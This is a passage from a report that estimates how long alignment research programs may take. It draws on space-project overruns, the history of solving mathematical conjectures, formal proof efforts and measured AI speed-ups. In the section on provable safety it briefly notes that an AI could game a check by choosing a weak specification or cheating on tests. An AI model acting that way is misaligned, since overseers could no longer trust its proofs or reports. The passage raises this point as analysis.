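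Prince's finding and the more favourable ones can both be right, because Prince started from the project teams' own estimates, while most favourable studies start from NASA's official commitment, which includes the reserve. In a slightly different set of 13 missions, average cost growth was 20.4 percent from the teams' estimates and 4.5 percent from the official ones. The teams were apparently as optimistic as ever, but NASA had learned to make more realistic commitments than theirs. This helps anyone relying on the date, but it does not make the project finish sooner.

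Realistic budgets may still speed up a portfolio of missions, since one mission's overrun often takes money from the next. In simulations reported in *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting NASA Science* (Bitten and Hunt, 2017), the first 20 missions took 25.8 years to launch when budgets were set at a 20 percent chance of success, NASA's historical level, and 23.1 years when they were set at 70 percent. A lone moonshot would not get this benefit.

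Calculating a plan's chance of success also requires a list of tasks. NASA gave Webb's 2011 plan a 66 percent chance of success, and the telescope launched more than three years after the planned date. One miss at those odds proves little, but the calculation could include only the problems that people had thought of. That limit would matter far more for agent theory, where many of the steps are unknown.

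### What the punctual programs had in common

Five features help explain these records. The first is a known principle, meaning someone has already shown that the central method works. The second is a repeatable unit, which lets a team learn from the early units how long the later ones will take. The third is parallel work, which keeps one late part from delaying the rest. The fourth is early feedback, which exposes mistakes while they are still easy to fix. The fifth is a stable goal, which keeps finished work useful.

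The table shows scores for the three past programs and the three alignment programs. The alignment scores are based on each program's full goals. All the scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Feature | Genome | Apollo | Webb | Provable safety | Brain emulation | Agent theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known principle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
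| Repeatable unit | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Parallel work | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Early feedback | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Stable goal | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Overrun multiplier | 0.83 | 0.95 | 2.5 (from 2009) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Provable safety scores well for ordinary software because engineers can verify one component at a time and use a proof checker to find out quickly whether each proof is valid. The full goal scores lower because it requires a much broader world model. The score for a stable goal is low because ARIA changed Safeguarded AI.

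Mapping a brain is the one part of brain emulation that closely resembles the genome project. It requires repeating the same imaging and tracing millions of times, labs can split the work across many microscopes, and the price has been falling fast. The rest of brain emulation lacks these advantages.

Agent theory has the worst scores. Theorems don't work as units of progress, because the next one may be a hundred times harder than the last. Several people can pursue different ideas at once, but the later steps depend on somebody finding the right one. Agent theory gets a middling score for a stable goal because Wentworth changed his target.

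These features come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, and it is easy to make five features fit three programs. Programs can also overrun despite having some of the favorable features. The National Ignition Facility had a stable goal and feedback after every shot, but ignition still took about four times as long as planned. Artemis is late even though it relies on a principle that Apollo proved. The scores are reasonable grounds for expecting agent theory to overrun by more than brain mapping, but not for estimating a multiplier for either.

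### The programs nobody remembers

People who propose a moonshot often compare it to Apollo or the Human Genome Project, which are both famous largely because they worked. Suppose 40 ambitious programs begin and four finish on time. If three of those four become famous, along with three of the other 36, then half of the famous programs finished on time, compared with one in ten of all the programs.

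NASA's Constellation program, which aimed to return to the Moon and then go on to Mars, was cancelled in 2010 after serious delays and cost overruns. The New Atlantis' *Getting Over 'Apolloism'* (2016) criticises the belief that success in space requires repeating Apollo's approach, after hundreds of billions of dollars spent on human spaceflight had produced little more than a space station. An alignment program that cites Apollo should have at least some of what Apollo had, starting with a government willing to more than double the engineers' budget.

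GAO's 53 projects are a fairer sample than any list of famous ones, because GAO includes every NASA project above a set cost. But the sample leaves out projects that NASA cancelled before the last phase of development, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that a project never finishes.

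## How long theories and machine-checked proofs have taken

Agent theory has nothing to launch or assemble, and provable safety depends on a verifier producing proofs, so both are closer to mathematics and software verification than to railways or reactors. Mathematics also has convenient records, because historians usually know when someone posed a conjecture (a precise statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved) and when someone settled it. Those records describe human work, and AI has since changed the pace. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved more than half the problems in one research-level test.

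### Counting the problems nobody has solved

In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in New Scientist that mathematicians had about a 50 percent chance of settling the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem is whether computers can quickly find every answer that they can quickly check. They based the estimate on how long 18 famous problems took to solve. Readers objected that the sample left out every unsolved problem. P versus NP is still unsolved in 2026.

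Suppose mathematicians solved three problems after 10, 30 and 60 years, and three others are still open after 20, 50 and 80 years. The median for the solved problems is 30 years, but that ignores the three open problems, two of which have already been open longer than that.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include them. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t), the share of problems still open at age t:

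S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every age i, up to t, at which somebody solved a problem.

Here nᵢ is the number of problems known to have stayed open until that age, and dᵢ is the number solved at that age.

| Age in years | Known to be open until then | Solved then | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 83 percent |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 63 percent |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 31 percent |

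The 20-year-old problem counts at age 10 but not at age 30, because nobody knows yet whether it will still be unsolved then. The estimated median rises from 30 years to 60.

The method assumes that problems which leave the count early have the same prospects as those that stay. That is reasonable for conjectures, which leave early only because they were posed recently, but less so for research programs. MIRI's leaders stopped their research push because they had lost hope, so counting it as "still open after three years" would overstate its prospects.

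*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Bergal for the forecasting group AI Impacts, applied the method to conjectures listed on Wikipedia. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) also started from Wikipedia and found dates for 144 conjectures, 60 settled and 84 open. Its best simple model gives each conjecture a 1 percent chance of being settled each year, which makes the average wait 100 years and the median about 69.

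Neither figure is very reliable. People remember conjectures partly because they are hard, so both lists probably omit many that were settled within a few years or decades, and the half-lives may be too long. People may also have forgotten old conjectures that were never solved, which would make the half-lives too short. The number of new conjectures has also grown by about 2 percent a year, so most are young, and a young conjecture can only be listed as solved if it was solved quickly.

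Hisano and Sornette put the chance of settling P versus NP by 2024 at 41 percent, which looks like a mistake. They say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but 41 percent is almost exactly 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance of settling a conjecture within 53 years at a constant 1 percent a year. Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971, so 41 of those 53 years had passed without a solution by 2012. At the same rate, a problem still open then had only about an 11 percent chance of being settled by 2024.

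### When age predicts the remaining wait

If every conjecture had the same 1 percent chance each year, its age would be irrelevant. A problem open for 5 years and one open for 200 would both have a median of 69 years to go. This seems to contradict the rule from fusion research that a program has an even chance of needing at least as long again as it has already taken.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how the second rule can arise even when each problem's chance is constant. Suppose a problem has a fixed chance k of being solved per year, but nobody knows k, and every value between 0 and some maximum K is equally likely. The probability that the problem is still open after t years is the average of e^(−kt) over those values:

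(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt), which approaches 1/(Kt) as t grows.

If a problem has been open for T years, the probability that it stays open for at least another t years is about T/(T + t). This probability rises with T because a long time unsolved is evidence that the problem was hard from the start, not because the problem has become harder.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend the same formula for events that have never happened. Wentworth's search for a core theory of agents is five years old in December 2026, so the formula gives an even chance that it will take more than five more years and a one in three chance that it will take more than ten. If the search is instead dated from the research agenda that MIRI published in 2014, the formula gives an even chance that it will take more than 12 more years. The estimate therefore depends on whether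 the forecaster considers Wentworth's search and MIRI's agenda the same problem.

The rule also gives a month-old program an even chance of finishing within the next month, which is absurd for a moonshot. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it works badly for a young program when there is good reason to expect a long wait. It also assumes that people keep working at roughly the same rate. It eventually fails if the yearly chance of success is certain to be above some minimum, because a long enough wait then stops being informative.

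The conjecture data are not enough to determine which rule is better. Hisano and Sornette tried several other curves and found no significant difference in fit. Their rate is a reasonable starting point for a problem that resembles the famous conjectures. The age rule is more useful for a program that has been running for some years and whose difficulty nobody can judge.

### Programs to found or complete a subject

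Agent theorists are still looking for the right definitions, whereas a conjecture already has an exact statement. Attempts to lay the foundations of a subject, or to complete one, are therefore a closer comparison, but there are too few of them to calculate a half-life.

In the early 1920s David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the time, proposed to put all of mathematics on a fixed set of axioms and to prove, using only elementary reasoning that nobody could doubt, that the axioms would never produce a contradiction. By 1928 he believed that his colleagues needed only one more elementary theorem to finish the proof for a large part of mathematics.

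Two years later Kurt Gödel announced that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He soon showed that such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians accept that this made Hilbert's original goal impossible. The program had run for about ten years, and its maturation time is infinite. Counting finished steps in 1928 would have suggested the program was almost done.

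Hilbert's program was still useful. It asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement, and that question led Alan Turing to define a computing machine in 1936.

The classification of finite simple groups did reach its goal. Groups are the mathematics of symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein laid out a 16-step plan for listing them all, and in 1983 he announced that the work was complete. But he had been misinformed about one large case, the "quasithin" groups, whose only proof was an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied the missing proof, more than 1,000 pages long, in 2004.

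The classification therefore took 11 years to be announced and 32 years to have its last known major gap closed. The delay did little harm because the list, which mathematicians had been using all along, turned out to be right. But a missing case of that size in a safety proof might be the one in which the AI system does something terrible.

An optimist about agent theory would cite Claude Shannon's theory of information. Shannon worked on it for most of the 1940s and published it in largely finished form in 1948. He defined how to measure information and proved a limit on how fast it can be sent reliably through a noisy channel. Engineers didn't find practical codes that came close to that limit until 1993.

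The eight or so years Shannon took to develop information theory are no more typical than Apollo's finishing on time, because the theory is famous for having worked. Shannon also worked at a telephone company, where engineers could already measure signals and noise, whereas agent theorists have no agreed way to measure goals or concepts.

### Flyspeck and the Liquid Tensor Experiment

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof, down to the axioms. In principle it is far more reliable than a human referee, but someone has to write the proof in a language the software can read. Records of that work are the closest thing to a track record for provable safety.

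Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. László Fejes Tóth proposed a detailed strategy for proving this in 1953. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, after more than four years of concentrated work. It combined a long text with large computer calculations, and the referees gave up before they could certify all of it. The full proof appeared in 2006.

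Hales grew frustrated with the wait and in January 2003 announced Flyspeck, a project to have a computer check the whole proof. Hales (2006) explains in *Introduction to the Flyspeck Project* that the proof was a natural choice because it relied on relatively few outside results. He estimated that the project would take about 20 work-years, or two years for a team of ten (University of Pittsburgh, *The Changing Nature of Proof*). In 2009, Hales, Harrison and colleagues still expected it to take 20 work-years and thought they were about halfway (*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*).

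The team finished the proof in 2014. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) estimates the total effort at 20 work-years, so the overrun multiplier for effort is about 1. The project still took more than 11 years, because Hales never had ten people working full-time from the start. Most of the work on the text began only in 2008, when the project received a government grant. A funder who read "20 work-years" as "two years with ten people" would have expected the proof far too early.

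This accuracy is impressive, but Hales already had a proof. Even so, the project needed new mathematics. His revised text had grown to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000, until Christian Marchal found a better way to divide up space in 2007. The checking also exposed errors that the referees had missed. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report correcting hundreds of small errors in the original text and one significant error in its hardest part.

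The Liquid Tensor Experiment went faster than expected. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a recent theorem by him and Dustin Clausen, because he was not completely sure of the proof. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin verified the part that worried Scholze within six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. Scholze was astonished by their speed, but he had set no deadline, so there is no exact ratio of actual to expected time. The volunteers could build on a large shared library of checked mathematics, and Scholze was available to answer questions.

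### Verified software

Around 1980, computer scientists thought the complete verification of real programs was about 30 years away, much as physicists thought of fusion. For verification, that estimate was about right. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished verifying seL4, the operating-system core that later flew on a helicopter in the DARPA tests. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 lines of code and was 200,000 lines long. The team left the code that starts the machine for later.

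In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues put the verification at about 20 person-years over four calendar years. Nearly half of that went into reusable tools and methods, and the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years. By 2009, Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France had spent about three person-years on CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). Neither project has a well-known original estimate to compare with these figures.

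| Project | Lines of proof | Person-years | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2009) | 42,000 | 3 | 14,000 |
| seL4 (2009) | 200,000 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Flyspeck (2014) | 500,000 | 20 | 25,000 |

The three teams used different languages and counted lines differently, yet their rates are within a factor of 2.5 of each other. A planner who knew how long a proof would be could therefore have made a decent guess at the effort, but the length is hard to know in advance. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues point out in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* that few projects have verified large real systems, so there is little experience to go on.

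Klein and colleagues looked for a pattern in seL4's own records. Effort rose in proportion to the length of a proof, but the length rose with the square of the size of the statement, which they measured by the number of definitions it depends on. Together these results suggest that

effort = c × s²,

where s is the size of the specification and c varies from project to project. Ten times the specification would then take 100 times the effort. On seL4's figures, that means 2,000 person-years instead of 20. If engineers could split the larger system into ten parts with separate proofs, the cost would be nearer 200, plus whatever it took to show that the parts work together.

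Klein and colleagues do not offer this as a forecasting formula. The figures for effort and statement size came from different pieces of the proof, and the squared relationship held for only about 50 of 200 entries in a large archive of other proofs. The entries where it held were mostly software proofs, though, so the relationship is a sensible warning for provable safety. A specification that covers harm to people would be far larger than one for an operating-system core, and it is hard to see how to split it up.

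Hales also warns against ever verifying code that wasn't written with verification in mind. He did this with one of his own old programs and found the work very unpleasant. A large neural network is a much worse case, because training sets its billions of numbers and no programmer chose any of them for clarity. This is a good argument for proving things about a small controller or checker around the network, as the original Safeguarded AI plan proposed.

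Proofs also have to be updated when the software changes. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the seL4 proof as the only one of its size that a team had kept up to date for almost a decade while the program evolved. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months would need proofs that can be updated within that time.

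### Using these records for alignment

Agent theory should get a much wider range of dates than a construction project. If the 1 percent rate applied, agent theory would have a 10 percent chance of succeeding within about 11 years and a 10 percent chance of taking more than 230. The 80th percentile would be 2.3 times the median, compared with 1.3 times for the railways' overrun multipliers. The 1 percent rate may be too low for agent theory, since few people have worked on it and some of its problems may be easier than the famous conjectures.

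The conjecture data also understate the probability that a program never succeeds, because Hisano and Sornette count a disproved conjecture as settled. A disproof is a good result for a mathematician, but it ends an alignment program that needs the statement to be true, as Gödel's theorems ended Hilbert's program. One famous failure isn't enough to estimate this probability, but a forecast for agent theory that sets it near zero needs a specific reason.

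Turning a theorem into something people can rely on takes further time. Shannon's limit took 45 years, and CompCert took seven years to go from its first public release in 2008 to a commercial version in 2015. Wentworth's plan allows about five years to put its theory into practice, which is less than either. But AI developers who badly needed a result might adopt it faster than the makers of aircraft software adopt a new compiler.

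## How far AI assistance can shorten each kind of program

AI systems can now do much of the work of developing theories and machine-checked proofs, so the next program will probably go faster than earlier ones. The speedup often depends more on how much of the program AI can take over than on how quickly it works.

### A formula for the total speed-up

Suppose AI does a share p of a program's work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A program that would have taken one year now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so

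total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer processors in 1967.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80 percent | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

As s grows, the total speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). If AI can help with only 40 percent of a program, even an infinitely fast AI cannot make the whole program twice as fast. In software development, Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of the work, so doubling the speed of coding makes the whole job only 14 to 21 percent faster.

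The share p has to be a share of calendar time. If a lab traces neurons while a year-long animal experiment runs, an AI that does all the tracing saves hundreds of hours of work, but the project still takes a year.

The formula also assumes that the steps stay the same. It underestimates the speedup if AI finds a way to avoid a slow step, and overestimates it if people have to spend extra time checking the AI's output.

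### What AI has done for mathematics and proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Solving 3-SAT means determining whether any combination of values for a set of true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, a proof assistant, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

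On the same day, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but objected that it gave too little credit to the human work it relied on. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November.

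The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved a few weeks later. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They released about 17 million lines of code but no paper explaining it. At the rates people achieved on CompCert, seL4 and Flyspeck, writing that much code would have taken 680 to 1,700 person-years. The comparison is rough, because an AI may use many more lines than a person would.

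AI also translates existing proofs into checkable form much faster than people. In 2025 Math Inc. announced that its AI system had formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks. Terence Tao, Alex Kontorovich and their collaborators had worked on it for 18 months without finishing. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, describes how Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

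The conjecture records are therefore a poor guide to how long a precisely stated problem will now stay open. Nobody knows yet what should replace the 1 percent yearly chance of a solution drawn from those records, partly because AI's successes get far more attention than its failed attempts.

If AI can disprove a program's central conjecture in the first year, instead of after ten years as with Hilbert's program, it also saves the funder nine years of spending, though the program is no more likely to succeed.

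### Does the theorem mean what people intended?

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) explains how the Lean community answered them for the Riemann hypothesis within about a day.

Dozens of people compiled the code, and the proof files they exported were identical. Two separate tools confirmed that nobody had altered a definition or added an axiom. Several independently written checkers accepted the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof, one of them in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

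Buzzard also asked whether the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof assistant will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This was easy to answer here because Lean's shared library already contained a definition of the hypothesis that number theorists and Lean experts had examined many times.

There is no agreed definition of harm on which to base a safety specification for a general-purpose AI. The zlib proof shows how a specification can fall short even for a simple program. Its theorem says that decompressing a compressed file recovers the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies it. Programmers would notice immediately that such a program compresses nothing, but a gap in a definition of harm could be much harder to see.

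In the warehouse robot example, the team planned 6 months for the world model, 4 for the specification and 14 for the proof. If AI makes the proof 20 times faster, it takes about three weeks, and the total falls from 24 months to 10.7. That makes the whole program about 2.2 times faster, and even an instant proof would make it only 2.4 times faster. To do much better, the team needs AI that also helps with the world model and the specification. AI can draft equations and rules, but someone still has to measure how the robot brakes and how people walk around it.

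For a general-purpose AI, the world model and specification would probably be a much larger share of the work. Checking a model of people and institutions seems to require waiting to see whether its predictions come true.

Davidad pointed out to ARIA that proof checkers also give AI systems better feedback during training. A proof has to cover every case, whereas a program can pass a set of tests by cheating on those particular cases. This feedback should make AI better at proving things. But if the AI also writes the specification, it can make its job easier by choosing a weak one, and the proof checker will still accept the proof.

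### Agent theory and the problem of judging ideas

AI could speed up proofs in agent theory once the field has the right definitions. John Wentworth expects to hand some of the work to AI if powerful systems arrive soon, but thinks human understanding will remain the main bottleneck. Somebody has to tell real progress from "slop", meaning text that looks like research but adds nothing. Wentworth therefore plans to keep working on the foundations until very late.

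Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, was more hopeful in 2022. He argued that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, so people could supervise AI systems that do most of the research. Mathematics is a good example, since checking the Riemann proof took a day and the problem had been open for 167 years.

People disagree about how far AI can shorten conceptual work, and much depends on how well reviewers can tell good ideas from bad ones. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are real advances. A reviewer who skims them recognises 9 of the 10 but also passes 10 percent of the 990 bad ones, leaving 108 ideas to study properly. At a week each, that takes about two years. A reviewer who recognises the same 9 but passes only 1 percent of the bad ideas has about 19 to study, which takes less than five months. Generating the ideas ten times faster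 would not save either reviewer much time.

The current evidence favours Wentworth. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested models on tasks that require judgement as well as on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a skill close to the one needed to filter ideas about agency.

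This could change quickly. The full report on those tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Claude's suggestion to Alpöge also shows that AI can contribute an important idea, not just routine steps, although in that case a proof assistant could confirm that the idea worked.

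Some of Wentworth's research should be easier to speed up than the rest. One approach is to train several kinds of neural network on images or video of physical systems and check whether they represent those systems similarly. AI agents could run many such experiments at once. His other approach looks for the properties of a physical system that make certain concepts fit it well, which depends more on finding the right definitions. He thinks progress on either would make the other much easier, so faster experiments might eventually help with the definitions.

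If AI could speed up 40 percent of this work fivefold, the core theory would take about two-thirds as long. The 40 percent is a guess, and Leike would presumably choose a higher number.

### Brain emulation and the pace of physical work

Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool released in 2025 that traces neurons for brain mapping, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. According to Schons, people using it can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of brain tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 400 cubic millimetres would still take about 6 million hours to proofread, or a year's work for roughly 3,000 people.

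The Wellcome Trust estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion. Dividing that by 80 gives about $90–260 million, which would make imaging the larger expense, at $200–300 million using Wellcome's methods.

AI shortens the schedule much less than it reduces the cost. Wellcome expected the project to take up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging on 20 electron microscopes. If the other 12 years of work came after the imaging and went 80 times faster, the project would still take a little over five years, a speed-up of about 3.3 times. More AI would then save almost no time, but more microscopes or faster imaging methods would help.

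Schons doubts that gains from separate advances can be multiplied, with good reason, since different tools may remove the same work. If better software eliminates 90 percent of tracing errors and coloured labels also eliminate 90 percent, the two together would eliminate 99 percent only if they caught errors independently. If both mostly fix the easy errors, people still have to correct the hard ones.

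Recording and learning are harder to speed up. An experiment on how a mouse forms memories over several days takes several days, however good the software is. AI can choose better experiments, so researchers need fewer of them.

AI far more capable than people would face similar limits, even if it could trace neurons at no cost, design every experiment well and write the emulation software in an afternoon.

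- Preparing brain tissue with chemicals would still take at least several weeks.
- Neurons grown in a dish need several months to mature before anyone can measure how they change with experience.
- Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers would want to test the whole process on at least one mouse before using a human brain. That would take several more months.
- Scanning a human brain in one year might need about 16,000 microscopes, and finishing in three months would need about four times as many.

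Human emulation would take about six months after such an AI arrived, assuming some of this work overlaps, everything works the first time, and money is no obstacle. More than a year is more likely, especially if researchers want to test on monkeys or check how the emulation behaves over long periods. These estimates are rough and assume nobody finds a much faster way to scan a brain.

If very capable AI arrives soon and brain emulation follows a year later, emulation would come well before Schons's date of the late 2040s. But it would still be a year too late to make that AI safe, unless AI developers agreed to wait.

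### How much faster is research going already?

People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 programmers who knew their projects well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed the saving was 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

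Those tools are now old. In a follow-up with newer ones, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4 percent less for 47 new ones. Both results were also consistent with no speed-up. The true effect was probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers kept some tasks out of the study that they did not want to do without AI.

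Surveys give higher numbers. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive chart that is merely nice to have. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains.

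METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer pilot, measured performance rather than relying on what people believe. It gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared the two models with each other, not with working without AI, and the task had an unusually clear measure of success.

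The best evidence about a whole research organisation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.8.

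The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer work or counting gains more loosely.

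AI appears to improve faster on benchmarks than in daily work. Kinniment and colleagues measured tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and found that the length of task an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. An alignment planner who relies on the benchmark trend may therefore expect far too much from AI assistance.

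Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments was already preventing large gains, but still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later. Agent theory needs fewer large experiments, so the difficulty of judging ideas is more likely to limit it than a shortage of computing power.

For alignment moonshots, these results suggest that AI assistance today gives a modest speed-up, perhaps 1.4 to 2 times, on work with quick, clear feedback. They provide little evidence about theoretical research without such feedback, where the gain could be much smaller.

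### When AI help becomes the optimistic assumption

A planner who allows for delays can undo that correction by assuming that AI will greatly speed up the whole program. Suppose past projects suggest that a program will take 12 years, and the planner expects AI to work five times as fast. Dividing the whole schedule by five gives 2.4 years. But if AI can help with only 40 percent of the work, the rest still takes 7.2 years, and the estimate should be about 8.2 years.

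Timing matters as well. If the program would take W years at today's pace and AI that raises the overall pace by a factor of S arrives after a years, the program takes

a + (W − a)/S years.

A program that would take 12 years without AI takes about 4.3 years if an AI that makes the work 2.8 times faster is available now, and about 6.9 years if that AI arrives in four years. Planners who count on help from a future model should give the date they expect it and how confident they are in that date.

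Uncertainty about the speed-up also makes the average wait longer than the average speed-up implies. If S is equally likely to be 1 or 5 for a 12-year program, the program will take either 12 years or 2.4, an average of 7.2. Dividing 12 years by the average speed-up of 3 gives only 4. A forecaster should calculate the duration for each possible speed-up before combining the results.

Forecasters can also expect too little from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. Davidad told ARIA in November 2025 that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A range from almost no speed-up to a very large one is a more honest forecast than any single number.

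### Redundant work and a moving deadline

AI progress can shorten a program by making part of it unnecessary, as happened when ARIA cancelled Safeguarded AI's main machine-learning award. A funder can look for such parts by asking which tools general AI companies will probably build anyway. Proof-writing models are a likely example, since mathematicians and software companies want them too. Few people outside alignment have a reason to write a formal definition of harm, so that work is unlikely to get done outside an alignment program.

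Leaving work to others is risky because the expected AI abilities may arrive late, or the companies that have them may not share them. The program would then have a gap that nobody has worked on. A small backup project would take some resources but limit the delay.

AI assistance also speeds up the development of the systems that alignment programs are meant to make safe. Suppose a safety program needs 12 years at today's pace and powerful AI is 15 years away, leaving three years to spare. If AI makes the safety program 1.5 times faster and AI development twice as fast, the program finishes in 8 years instead of 12, but powerful AI arrives in 7.5 years, so the program is half a year late.

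## Working out an estimate, step by step

A forecaster can turn the evidence on past projects and AI assistance into an estimate in seven steps: fix the stage, record the proponent's date, choose and weight reference classes, apply a multiplier and a spread, set the probability that the project never finishes, adjust for AI help, and report dates with probabilities. The main example is a new agent-theory team that starts today and plans to take eight years, Wentworth's inside-view estimate in 2021. The inputs are illustrative, and a forecaster could reasonably choose others.

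### The stage and the stated date

A funder who wants protection from powerful AI needs to know when people will use the results, which is the last stage. Earlier stages are easier to forecast and check. The eight-year estimate covers finding the theory and making it work at full scale, when researchers can redirect the goals of a leading AI system. It doesn't include the time developers would need to adopt the method.

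The forecaster then writes down the proponent's date, the start date it is counted from, and its conditions: the budget, any earlier success the plan depends on, and how much AI help it assumes. Proponents often have more than one date. The inside-view date is usually the best one to use, because the multipliers from past projects were also measured against plans. A best-case date, such as those in davidad's roadmap, needs a larger multiplier.

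### Choosing and weighting reference classes

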